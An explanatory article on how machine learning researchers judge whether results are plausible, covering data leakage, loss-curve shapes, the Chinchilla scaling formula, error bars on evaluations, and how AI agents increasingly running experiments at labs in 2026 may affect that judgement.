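# Judging whether machine learning results are plausible: the intuition gained from training models, and whether it lasts when AI runs the experiments

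## What do researchers learn from training models that papers leave out?

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples. An engineer writes a model with many adjustable values, and training adjusts these values until the model does its task well. A research paper mostly reports a few final scores that compare a new method with older ones. The researchers saw much more than that, including many failures, and over the years they develop a sense of what a result should look like. They know roughly how fast errors should fall, how much a clever idea usually helps and how messy real data are. When a reported number doesn't fit, they suspect a mistake and look for it.

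### One small training run

Suppose a student wants a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. She has 10,000 reviews that people have labelled. She splits them into 8,000 for the model to learn from (training data), 1,000 for checking it during training (validation data), and 1,000 that she plans to use only at the end (test data). Her model takes the text of a review and outputs a probability that the review is positive. At the start, its adjustable values, called weights, are random, so its answers are little better than random guesses.

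Training repeats one small step. The program draws 32 reviews from the training data, runs the model on them and computes the loss, the number that training reduces. Here the loss is the model's average surprise at the correct labels. Surprise is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is 0.05 nats for a confident right answer (*p* = 0.95), 0.69 for a coin-flip (*p* = 0.5) and 3.00 for a confident wrong answer (*p* = 0.05). The program then uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to lower the loss a little, nudges them all and draws another 32 reviews. Language models train the same way, except that they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the loss is the average surprise per token. At a loss of 3 nats, a language model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in twenty.

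A loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps or the amount of data seen. The student watches one curve for the training data and another for the validation data, and stops after ten passes through the training reviews. The model labels 86.5% of the test reviews correctly. To judge that figure, she needs a baseline, an existing method to compare the new one with. Hers counts approving and disapproving words and scores 84%. The effect size, which is how much a change alters the measured result, is therefore 2.5 percentage points.

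Some of that could be luck. A random-number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the reviews, and its output depends on a single number, the seed. With five different seeds she gets accuracies between 85.9% and 87.2%, so if accuracy rises by half a point in one run after a later tweak, the tweak may not be the reason. The computer saves the code, the commands and all their output in run logs.

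If she publishes, the paper will contain the 84%, the 86.5% and perhaps the spread between seeds. It will probably leave out the run that scored 97%. Her first download had listed every review twice, and when she split the data at random, about four in five of the test reviews had a copy in the training data. The model had memorised those copies and scored its usual 86.5% on the rest, which averages to about 97% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 86.5%). This fault is called data leakage, which means that information about the test answers reaches the model during training or selection. No error message appeared, and she found the duplicates only because she did not believe that such a small model could beat word-counting by 13 points.

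### Faults that raise no error

Ordinary software often stops with an error when something is wrong, such as a missing file or text passed to a function that needs a number. Training code can be wrong and still run to the end, because training can lower the loss even with faulty data or settings. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, writes that training "fails silently" and that a misconfigured network will usually just perform a bit worse. In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors some of the training images but forgets to mirror their labels. The network still does fairly well because it can learn to recognise the mirrored images and correct for them.

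Teaching material also warns of silent failure. The Czech Technical University's lab slides *cnn debugging* call it the most common problem with neural networks, which include the student's model. The slides also list three mistakes people make when running a trained model: forgetting to load the trained weights, leaving the model in training mode, and preparing the inputs incorrectly. The first is easy to notice from the score, because a model without its trained weights answers more or less at random. A slight error in preparing the inputs is harder to notice, because it may lower the score by only a point or two, which could pass for a mediocre method. *5 tips for training neural networks*, a post from Imperial College London, recounts a case where a data pipeline cropped images in the wrong place and returned only zeros. Because that model did not train at all, the team at least had a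 reason to look for a bug.

An odd number is often the only symptom of a bug, so people who train models learn to judge whether a number looks right. They guess what a run will do, start it, and find out within minutes or days. When the guess is off, they can trace the cause in the logs, and their next guess is a little better. People who only read papers get much less of this feedback, because papers report the runs that seemed to work, and readers seldom learn afterwards that a number in a table came from a bug. The evidence for all this is testimony from practitioners, who have some reason to value a skill they spent so many hours learning. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much training models improves a machine learning researcher's judgement of other people's results.

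### Knowledge that its owner has not written down

The student could explain what bothered her about 97%, but an experienced researcher may glance at a loss curve, feel that the run has gone wrong, and need some time to work out why. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic account of this kind of knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with "things that we know but cannot tell". He wrote that he could ride a bicycle and swim, but this did not mean he could say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

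Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on countless small sensations of tilt and pressure. Polanyi argued that people cannot know such details in themselves while relying on them to attend to something else, and that focusing wholly on one detail destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole. On this account, a researcher looking at a loss curve takes in its slope, jitter and distance from the validation curve together, as a run that looks healthy or sick. Polanyi meant the idea to cover scientific work as well as bodily skill. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought that the informed guesses and hunches of exploratory work need not be something anyone can state as a proposition.

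A *tacit prior* is an expectation about results that a researcher has learned from experience and can apply but has not written down. In probability theory, a "prior" is what a person believes before seeing the evidence at hand. Polanyi was concerned with knowledge that its owner cannot state, but a tacit prior may simply be one that its owner never bothered to state. For example, a beginner or a computer program could apply the rule "A small model will not beat word-counting by 13 points on film reviews" once someone wrote it down. The ability to recognize from a loss curve that training is going wrong may be harder to pass on.

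### Twyman's law and the arithmetic behind it

People who work with other kinds of data have developed a similar suspicion. The Storytelling with Data blog post *interesting data is probably wrong* quotes a maxim named after Tony Twyman, a pioneer of audience research for British television and radio: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." Inverted Passion's *Twyman's law* gives an example from a software company, where home page visitors who used Windows signed up for a free trial at a rate 400% higher than those who used Macs. Someone in marketing suggested that Mac users had a better eye for design and disliked the page. The real cause was an automated testing service that the company had recently installed. Part of the danger is that a team can nearly always find a reasonable explanation for a striking number, as this one did.

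Twyman's law holds where mistakes produce extreme figures more often than reality does. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this condition into a number. Suppose that 5% of research reports contain a fault that inflates the result. Suppose also that 40% of the faulty reports show a gain of more than 10 points over the baseline, and that only 1% of the sound reports do. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Among 10,000 reports they give the following counts:

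| | Gain above 10 points | Smaller gain | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating fault | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| No such fault | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a fault | 68% | 3% | 5% |

The chance of a fault given a large gain is (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.0295, or about 0.68. Given a smaller gain, it is (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.03.

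A surprisingly large gain is therefore evidence of a fault. Before looking at the result, a reader should put the chance of a fault at one in twenty, and after seeing a gain above 10 points, at about two in three. The increase comes entirely from the difference between 40%, the share of faulty results with gains that large, and 1%, the share of sound ones. The 1% is the kind of estimate that a tacit prior supplies. A newcomer who believes that a fifth of sound methods bring gains above 10 points would put the chance of a fault at only about 10%, and would probably read on. His logic is valid, but he doesn't know how rarely sound methods produce such large gains.

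Even the well-informed reader raises false alarms. Of the 295 reports she flags, 95 are correct, and any real breakthrough is likely to be among those 95. A striking number is therefore a good reason to check the logs, but not enough to reject the report.

The other lesson is that faults with ordinary-looking results go unnoticed. A modest gain lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to 3%, and 300 of the 500 faulty reports show no more than a modest gain, so a reader who investigates only surprising results will miss three faults in five. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 test film reviews had copies in the training data, instead of 800. The model would have gained only about four extra correct answers, because it would have labelled the other 26 correctly anyway. Four answers are worth 0.4 points, which is well inside the spread between seeds. No amount of experience would make that figure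 look odd, so somebody would have to search the data for duplicates to find the fault.

These missed faults matter more when faults are more common. If 20% of reports were faulty and the other assumptions stayed the same, a report of a large gain would have a 91% chance of being faulty, and a report of a modest gain would still have a 13% chance. This is relevant to any new source of reports whose fault rate nobody yet knows well.

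### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents are such a source. An agent is a language model that works through a task by writing code, running commands and reacting to the output. An AI-written report is an agent's account of experiments it ran, with or without human supervision. In September 2026, two of the leading AI laboratories published figures on how much of their own research agents now do.

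On 17 September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At that level the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

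OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

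These figures are self-reported and uncertain. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the change to AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*. Outsiders cannot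 easily check that estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Speed also doesn't guarantee quality. On 17 November, Epoch AI, the organisation behind the automation scale, announced in *Our latest work* that it had tried six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard it sets for employees.

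People therefore still have to judge what the agents produce, and at OpenAI they still decide which ideas and results to pursue. But agents are taking over some of the work through which researchers used to acquire that judgement. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers came to use agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Beginners have usually learned by reproducing published papers, and agents can now do much of that too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must replicate a paper's results from its code and data. Success on it rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. These changes could strengthen or weaken researchers' judgement. Experiments per active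 experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, so a researcher there may now see more results than ever while watching fewer of the runs that produced them.

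## What should a training loss curve look like, and what does a strange one mean?

Expectations about the loss curve are the easiest to put into numbers of all those people pick up from training models. A language model's loss nearly always starts at a value anyone can calculate, falls steeply, then declines slowly for a long stretch and, in most modern runs, drops further towards the end. Researchers know roughly what causes each part, so an unusual shape hints at what went wrong or which harmless setting differs.

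### The height at step 0

An untrained language model hasn't learned which tokens are more likely, so it should give them all roughly equal probability. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each token has probability 1/50,257, the loss is ln(50,257), or 10.82 nats, whatever the text. For Meta's Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, the starting loss should be about 11.76 nats. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* includes comparing the measured starting loss with the expected value among its early checks, and this takes only a single batch.

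A higher starting loss usually means that the untrained model is overconfident. The model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the random scores have standard deviation σ around their average, the loss starts near ln(50,257) + σ²/2. A σ of 1 adds half a nat, which training soon removes. A σ of 3 adds 4.5 nats, for a starting loss of about 15.3, and suggests that the last layer's initial weights are far too large. But a starting loss of 15.6 may only mean that the program reports bits instead of nats, since log₂(50,257) = 15.6. A starting loss in the thousands suggests that the code sums the token losses instead of averaging them.

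A lower start can be deliberate. The run may begin from already trained weights, or the programmer may have set the last layer to reproduce the overall frequency of each token, as Karpathy recommends for unbalanced data. A lower start is harmful when it comes from an error in averaging the loss. Programs add meaningless padding tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. If a third of the positions are padding and the code counts each as a prediction with zero loss, the curve starts at 7.2 and stays a third too low.

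The rest of the recipe also has the researcher predict each result before checking it, starting in the first minutes of a project. A model that receives only zeros as input should do worse than one that receives the real data. This test is particularly useful because a model that ignores its input can still produce a plausible loss curve, at least for a while. A model trained repeatedly on a single batch of as few as two examples should reach the lowest achievable loss, and if it doesn't, there is a bug. A slightly larger model should reach a lower training loss. Karpathy also decodes the exact numbers that enter the network back into images or text to catch mistakes in data preparation. He adds complications one at a time and checks that each brings the improvement he expected.

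### The steep fall and the long slope

It can do so because the early fall requires very little knowledge of language. In a language with four tokens, where one makes up 70% of all text and the others 10% each, giving every token equal probability produces a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. A model that has learned only the four frequencies has a loss of 0.94, although it makes the same prediction whatever text came before.

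Real language models learn simple word frequencies before they make much use of context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) finds that models' predictions first come close to the overall frequencies of single words, then approach the frequencies of word pairs, and only later move away from both as the models use more context. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds something similar inside the Pythia models, a family whose developers published many intermediate versions. A representation of token frequency is missing from the random starting weights but is in place within a few thousand steps. So if a curve drops steeply and then levels off at the loss a model would get by predicting from token frequencies alone, this suggests that the model is not using the context, perhaps because a bug scrambles the inputs or pairs them with the wrong targets.

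In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and the change can be quite sudden. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this change loss deceleration. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them. Compared with smaller models, larger models reach a lower loss before the bend and have a steeper line after it.

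A straight line on such a plot is a power law, which means that each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the loss that more data could still remove. With an exponent of 0.28, the value in the best-known fit for language models, that fraction is about 18%. The gains keep shrinking but do not stop. On ordinary axes the curve soon looks flat, and beginners often conclude that training has finished. Karpathy once accidentally left a model training over the winter break and returned to find that it had beaten the best published result.

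### The drop when the learning rate decays

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Most runs raise it from near zero over a short warm-up, hold it high, and lower it towards the end. As the learning rate comes down, the loss often falls faster than it had for a long time. An experienced reader expects this drop and would worry if it were missing, though a newcomer may suspect a bug.

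The functional scaling law, which *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses and extends, accounts for this. The formula splits the loss into a floor, a part that shrinks as the sum of all learning rates so far grows, and a part due to noise. The noise arises because each small batch gives only a rough estimate of the right direction, and every step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate. Halving the rate therefore halves the progress per step but cuts the new noise to a quarter. This is why a high rate is useful early on, when the model has the most to learn, and a low rate is useful at the end, when it lets the noise die away.

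Tissue and Wang (2024) give a simpler version in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*: L = L₀ + A·S₁^−α − C·S₂. Here L is the loss at a given step, S₁ is the area under the learning-rate curve up to that step, S₂ measures how much the rate has come down, and L₀, A, C and α are constants. After fitting the constants on one or two runs, they could predict the loss at any step under other schedules. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) reports similar success with a more detailed formula and at most three runs.

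Plotting the learning rate under the loss helps explain changes in the curve. A late drop is normal when it coincides with the learning rate decay, but a drop with no change in the rate needs another explanation, such as a switch to easier text. If the curve goes flat too soon, the rate may have already reached zero. Karpathy warns that code borrowed from another project often lowers the rate after a fixed number of passes through the data. That number was chosen for the original dataset, and on a different one the rate may reach zero before the model has learned much.

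### Steps, spikes and divergence

An epoch is one pass through the training data. In a run with several epochs, the training loss can step down when a new one starts, because the model has already partly memorised the text. The validation loss shows no such step. In a small run like the student's, the step is harmless as long as the validation loss still improves. In a run that supposedly uses each text only once, a step means the data repeat somewhere. Large projects seldom show one clean step, because they mix sources of different sizes. The 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, included about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only 0.13 of a pass through the GitHub code.

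Spikes, where the loss jumps within a few steps and then usually comes back down, look more alarming. Many people first suspect bad data, which is sometimes the cause. Google's teaching exercises on loss curves list invalid numbers in the input and bursts of outliers from poor shuffling as causes of a sharp jump. In large runs, the state of the model matters too. The team behind PaLM, a Google language model, dealt with spikes by going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and skipping some data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that the team also fed the suspect batches to other checkpoints and the spikes did not return, so the batches could not have caused the spikes on their own.

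A loss spike can occur when the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature *h*, one update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*h*. If η*h* is more than 2, that factor is below −1, so each update overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and a learning rate of 0.95. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the weights then settle in a flatter part of the valley and the spike does no lasting harm. The curvature there is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95 = 2.11. It is still unknown whether spikes in large runs work this way.

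Another possible cause of a loss spike is Adam, the algorithm that many projects use to update the weights. It divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight). If the gradients stay tiny for a while, the average shrinks and the updates grow, until an ordinary gradient moves the weight too far. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a model with about 10 million weights whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the average in some layers was being multiplied by almost exactly 0.999 at each step. This matched the decay factor that Adam applies to old gradients, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to the average. Lowering the decay factor, which makes the average respond faster to new gradients, reduced the spikes.

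Sometimes the loss jumps and stays high. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports this happening while training MIST, a family of chemistry models. The jumps occurred with several different orderings of the data and never in models with fewer than ten layers. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps but led to a worse final loss. If the loss has not returned to its old trend, the usual remedy is to restart from a checkpoint before the jump.

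Sources differ on how well gradient size warns of trouble in the loss. The engineer jbetker (2023), in *Techniques for debugging neural networks*, advises plotting the overall size of the gradients because, in his experience, it starts to spike before a run diverges for good. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models of up to 375 billion parameters, finds that gradient size gives little warning of a loss spike. Both may be right, since a brief spike and a permanent breakdown are different events. Loss spikes can also occur well after the early phase of training. *K2-Horizon* defines a spike as a loss that is extreme compared with its recent history. In its 32-billion-parameter model, only 52% of spikes fell in the first 40% of training, compared with the vast majority in an earlier model from the same developers.

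Smaller oddities are more common. jbetker observes that small changes to a network usually move the whole curve up or down and rarely change its shape, so a new notch or a steadily widening gap is worth investigating. Several of the causes below come from his post and from Google's exercises.

| What the curve does | Harmless cause | Harmful cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitters widely | Small batches | Learning rate too high, or corrupt examples | Lower the rate, or train on a few trusted examples |
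| Rises and falls in regular waves | Similar texts stored together | Poor shuffling | Shuffle again and compare |
| Stays flat at the beginning | Warm-up of the learning rate | Weights that never update | Try to memorise one batch |
| Jumps after a restart | Reset of the plot's running average | Adam's averages lost | Compare the same batch before and after |
| Drops after a restart | Planned change of data | Data starting again from the beginning | Look at which texts the program loads |
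| Pulls away from the baseline's curve | A better method | More computation than the baseline had | Compare the cost of a step |

### When the loss is too low

A validation loss that rises while the training loss keeps falling is the standard sign of overfitting, where the model memorises its training data. There are exceptions, including grokking and double descent, where validation results improve again after a long stall or a decline. Validation loss can also be lower than training loss, which looks impossible to many newcomers because they expect a model to do best on the data it was trained on.

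When the validation loss is lower than the training loss, the program has usually measured the two under different conditions. Many models train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step and makes the training task harder, but the program turns it off for validation. Some programs also add a penalty for large weights to the training loss alone. The two losses may also come from different times. Suppose the training loss falls steadily from 3.4 to 3.0 during an epoch. A program that reports the average for the epoch prints 3.2. If it then measures a validation loss of 3.05 with the final weights, validation appears to be 0.15 nats better, although it is slightly worse than the training loss at that moment. To check whether the gap is real, one can freeze the weights, turn off dropout and measure both losses again in the same way.

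If the gap remains, the training and validation data differ. The validation texts may be easier, or there may be too few of them to give a stable average. The harmful cause is leakage, which means that copies of the validation texts are in the training data. In a run that uses each text once, the program computes the loss on each training batch before the model trains on it, so training and validation losses should be nearly equal. With leakage, the model has already trained on the validation texts but not on the next training batch, so the validation loss falls below the training loss.

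Comparing training and validation loss doesn't help when both are wrong. Karpathy mentions an off-by-one error that gives a language model the token it is supposed to predict, so the model learns to copy it. Both losses fall towards zero because the same faulty code computes them. Ordinary text is far too unpredictable for a loss of 0.1, which would mean that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 90%. The model is also likely to produce nonsense when it generates its own text, because the next token doesn't exist yet and there is nothing to copy.

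A partial leak is harder to spot. If the error affects one position in twenty, a loss of 2.53 becomes about 2.40, which looks like a good result. Karpathy describes a test that does not depend on the size of the loss. The programmer computes the gradient of one output with respect to every input. In a correct language model, the prediction for position *t* has a non-zero gradient only for positions 1 to *t* − 1. A non-zero gradient for any other position reveals a leak.

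### What the Chinchilla formula allows

To call a loss too low, a reader needs some idea of how low it could be. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, as researchers usually call the weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to design Chinchilla, and they fitted this formula to the final losses:

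L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss due to limited training.

Suppose someone reports a final loss of 2.0 for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The formula's middle term is 406.4/1,148 = 0.35 and its last term is 410.7/766 = 0.54, so it predicts a loss of 2.58. With unlimited data the last term would vanish, but the predicted loss would still be 2.04, so if the formula holds, this model could not reach 2.0 with any amount of data.

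Does it hold? Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original plots and fitted the formula again. They got L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. They also found more precise values of the original coefficients in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in the source file of their paper: a floor of 1.6934 and exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849. For the same model, the three versions give these losses:

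| Version | Floor | Due to size | Due to data | Predicted loss | Unlimited data | Unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| Original, precise | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the predicted loss by 0.06 nats, and rounding the floor and the other exponent lowers it by about 0.01. With precise coefficients, the original and refitted formulas both predict 2.53. They give different limits for unlimited data, which no experiment has tested, but every column shows a loss above 2.0. According to the last column, no model of any size should reach 2.0 on 20 billion tokens.

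Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula because two of the published results looked implausible. Hoffmann and colleagues had given one quantity a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The formula also implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the original team had trained Chinchilla with 20. One of the original authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged a quantity it should have summed, which made it stop too early without raising an error.

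The formula is less reliable for runs unlike those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that its predictions get worse the further the computing budget goes beyond those used for the fit. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) finds that fits based on typical amounts of data overestimate the benefit of much larger amounts. If so, the lowest loss a billion-parameter model can reach is higher than the table suggests, and a loss of 2.0 is even less plausible.

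The check also applies only to finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were clearly worse when the schedule for lowering the learning rate was more than 25% longer than the run. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there, so comparing it with the loss of a finished run unfairly favors the finished run.

Small faults go unnoticed here, as they did with the film reviews. Suppose a model has memorised part of its test text so well that its loss there is close to zero. That part must make up 21% of the text to lower the average loss from 2.53 to 2.0. A 3% overlap lowers it only to 2.45, which nobody would question on the basis of this formula.

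### Why a new tokenizer or dataset breaks the comparison

A reported loss of 2.0 can be legitimate if the model uses a different tokenizer. The loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. If one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, and the loss is 2.53 nats per token, the total is about 632 nats. A tokenizer with shorter pieces might cut the same passage into 316 tokens. A model that assigns the passage the same total probability would then have a loss of 632/316 = 2.0 nats per token, even though it is no better at predicting the text.

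The remedy is to divide by something the tokenizer cannot affect. Researchers often use bits per byte, which is the total surprise in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes. In plain English text, one character takes one byte, so both models in the example score 632/(0.693 × 1,000) = 0.91.

Losses on different data aren't directly comparable even in bits per byte, because some text is easier to predict. Chinchilla scored 0.337 bits per byte on a collection of GitHub code and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems. The floor in the formula also changes with the data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) lists a fitted floor of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a language model. That difference of half a nat is about as large as the gap between 2.53 and the suspicious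 2.0. Other coefficients change as well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had to refit the formula for C4, a widely used collection of web pages. For one large computing budget, the refitted formula recommends a model of 70 billion parameters, while the original recommends 40 billion.

So a reported loss that doesn't fit the formula is a reason to ask whether the tokenizer, data and measurement method match those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used their own MassiveText collection. It is rarely grounds for an accusation. The best comparison is a baseline that the same team trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. A report that gives a very low loss without this baseline omits the information readers most need. The loss could also reflect a real advance, since the formula's coefficients describe the training methods of 2022.

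### Predicting the whole curve

Experienced researchers compare a run with curves they remember, and since 2025 several groups have made that comparison precise. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained small models of different sizes, each for the length that makes the best use of its computing budget. They subtracted the estimated loss floor from each curve, then rescaled it so that training time and remaining loss both equalled 1 at the end. The curves lined up, a result they call collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves differed less between models than between seeds of the same model for much of the run.

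The reason can be worked out for a constant learning rate. Suppose the loss above the floor is t^−μ + p^−ν after *t* tokens with *p* parameters, in suitable units. Training each size for its best length *t*\* keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, so t\*^−μ = *r*·p^−ν with *r* = ν/μ. At a fraction *x* of the run, the rescaled loss is then

((x·t\*)^−μ + p^−ν) / (t\*^−μ + p^−ν) = (r·x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

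The number of parameters cancels out, so if both exponents are 0.3, a model of any size has about 12% more removable loss at the halfway point than at the end.

This gives engineers a reference curve for runs too expensive to repeat. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested it on Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In their original run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the trouble had begun near 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. Knowing this saved the team from searching the late training data for a cause. They found a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, which appeared only when the computers split each batch into pieces of certain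 sizes. After fixing it, they restarted from before the fault, and the curve followed the reference.

Curves can fail to collapse without a bug. They coincide only if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of tokens to parameters and a setting that controls how quickly old updates fade from the weights. Meta's Llama 2 models varied in these respects, and their curves do not match. In the longest Celerity runs, the larger models' training loss fell below the reference late in training, while their loss on held-out text stayed on the predicted path. That pattern looks more like memorisation than a bug.

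Language models can now make some of these predictions. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on 682 real training runs from public logs. The models received the first 20% of each curve, along with the settings, a description and some of the code, and had to predict the rest. A forecast that repeats the last visible value scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On the initial training of language models, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 and the best curve-fitting program, which received only the curve, scored 0.66. On reinforcement learning, where the curve shows a noisy reward, they scored 0.43 and 0.13. Both did much worse on runs uploaded by individual users, mostly because those logs contained few measurements.

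Some of the results suggest that language models can predict how a code change affects training, as well as extend a curve. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in one code change, which took effect only after the visible part of the curve. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read a description of the change and picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol three complete curves from related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. The study compares language models with forecasting programs, so it does not show how well researchers would do on the same runs.

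Failures were the hardest to foresee. The researchers mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. With false alarms allowed on one in five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it tracked the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the runs as failed.

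## How large an improvement is believable?

A run can have a healthy loss curve and still be no better than its baseline. To judge a claimed improvement, people who train models compare it with how much results vary by chance and how large real improvements usually are. The student with the film reviews had a rough idea of both. Her five seeds gave accuracies up to 1.3 points apart, and she knew that small models do not beat word-counting by 13 points.

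### Chance in the choice of questions

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 test questions correctly, which is 70%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool is then the standard error:

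√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

A second model that scores about 70% on a different 500 questions has the same standard error, 2.05 points. The two errors are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points. By convention, a difference is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 points here. A rise from 70% to 75% between two such sets of questions is therefore not enough to show an improvement.

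The team can measure the difference more precisely by giving both models the same questions. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right then affect the difference. If there are *d* of them among *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √*d*/*n*. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, *d* is about 105. For two versions of the same model, *d* might be only 25.

| Comparison | Questions only one model gets right | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
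|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | – | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Same questions, correlation 0.5 | 105 | 2.05 points | 4.0 points |
| Same questions, very similar models | 25 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

A 3-point gain is therefore convincing only in the last row. Readers cannot tell which row applies from two average scores alone, so Miller asks authors to also publish the paired standard error or the correlation.

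The formulas assume that each question is a separate draw, but many tests ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

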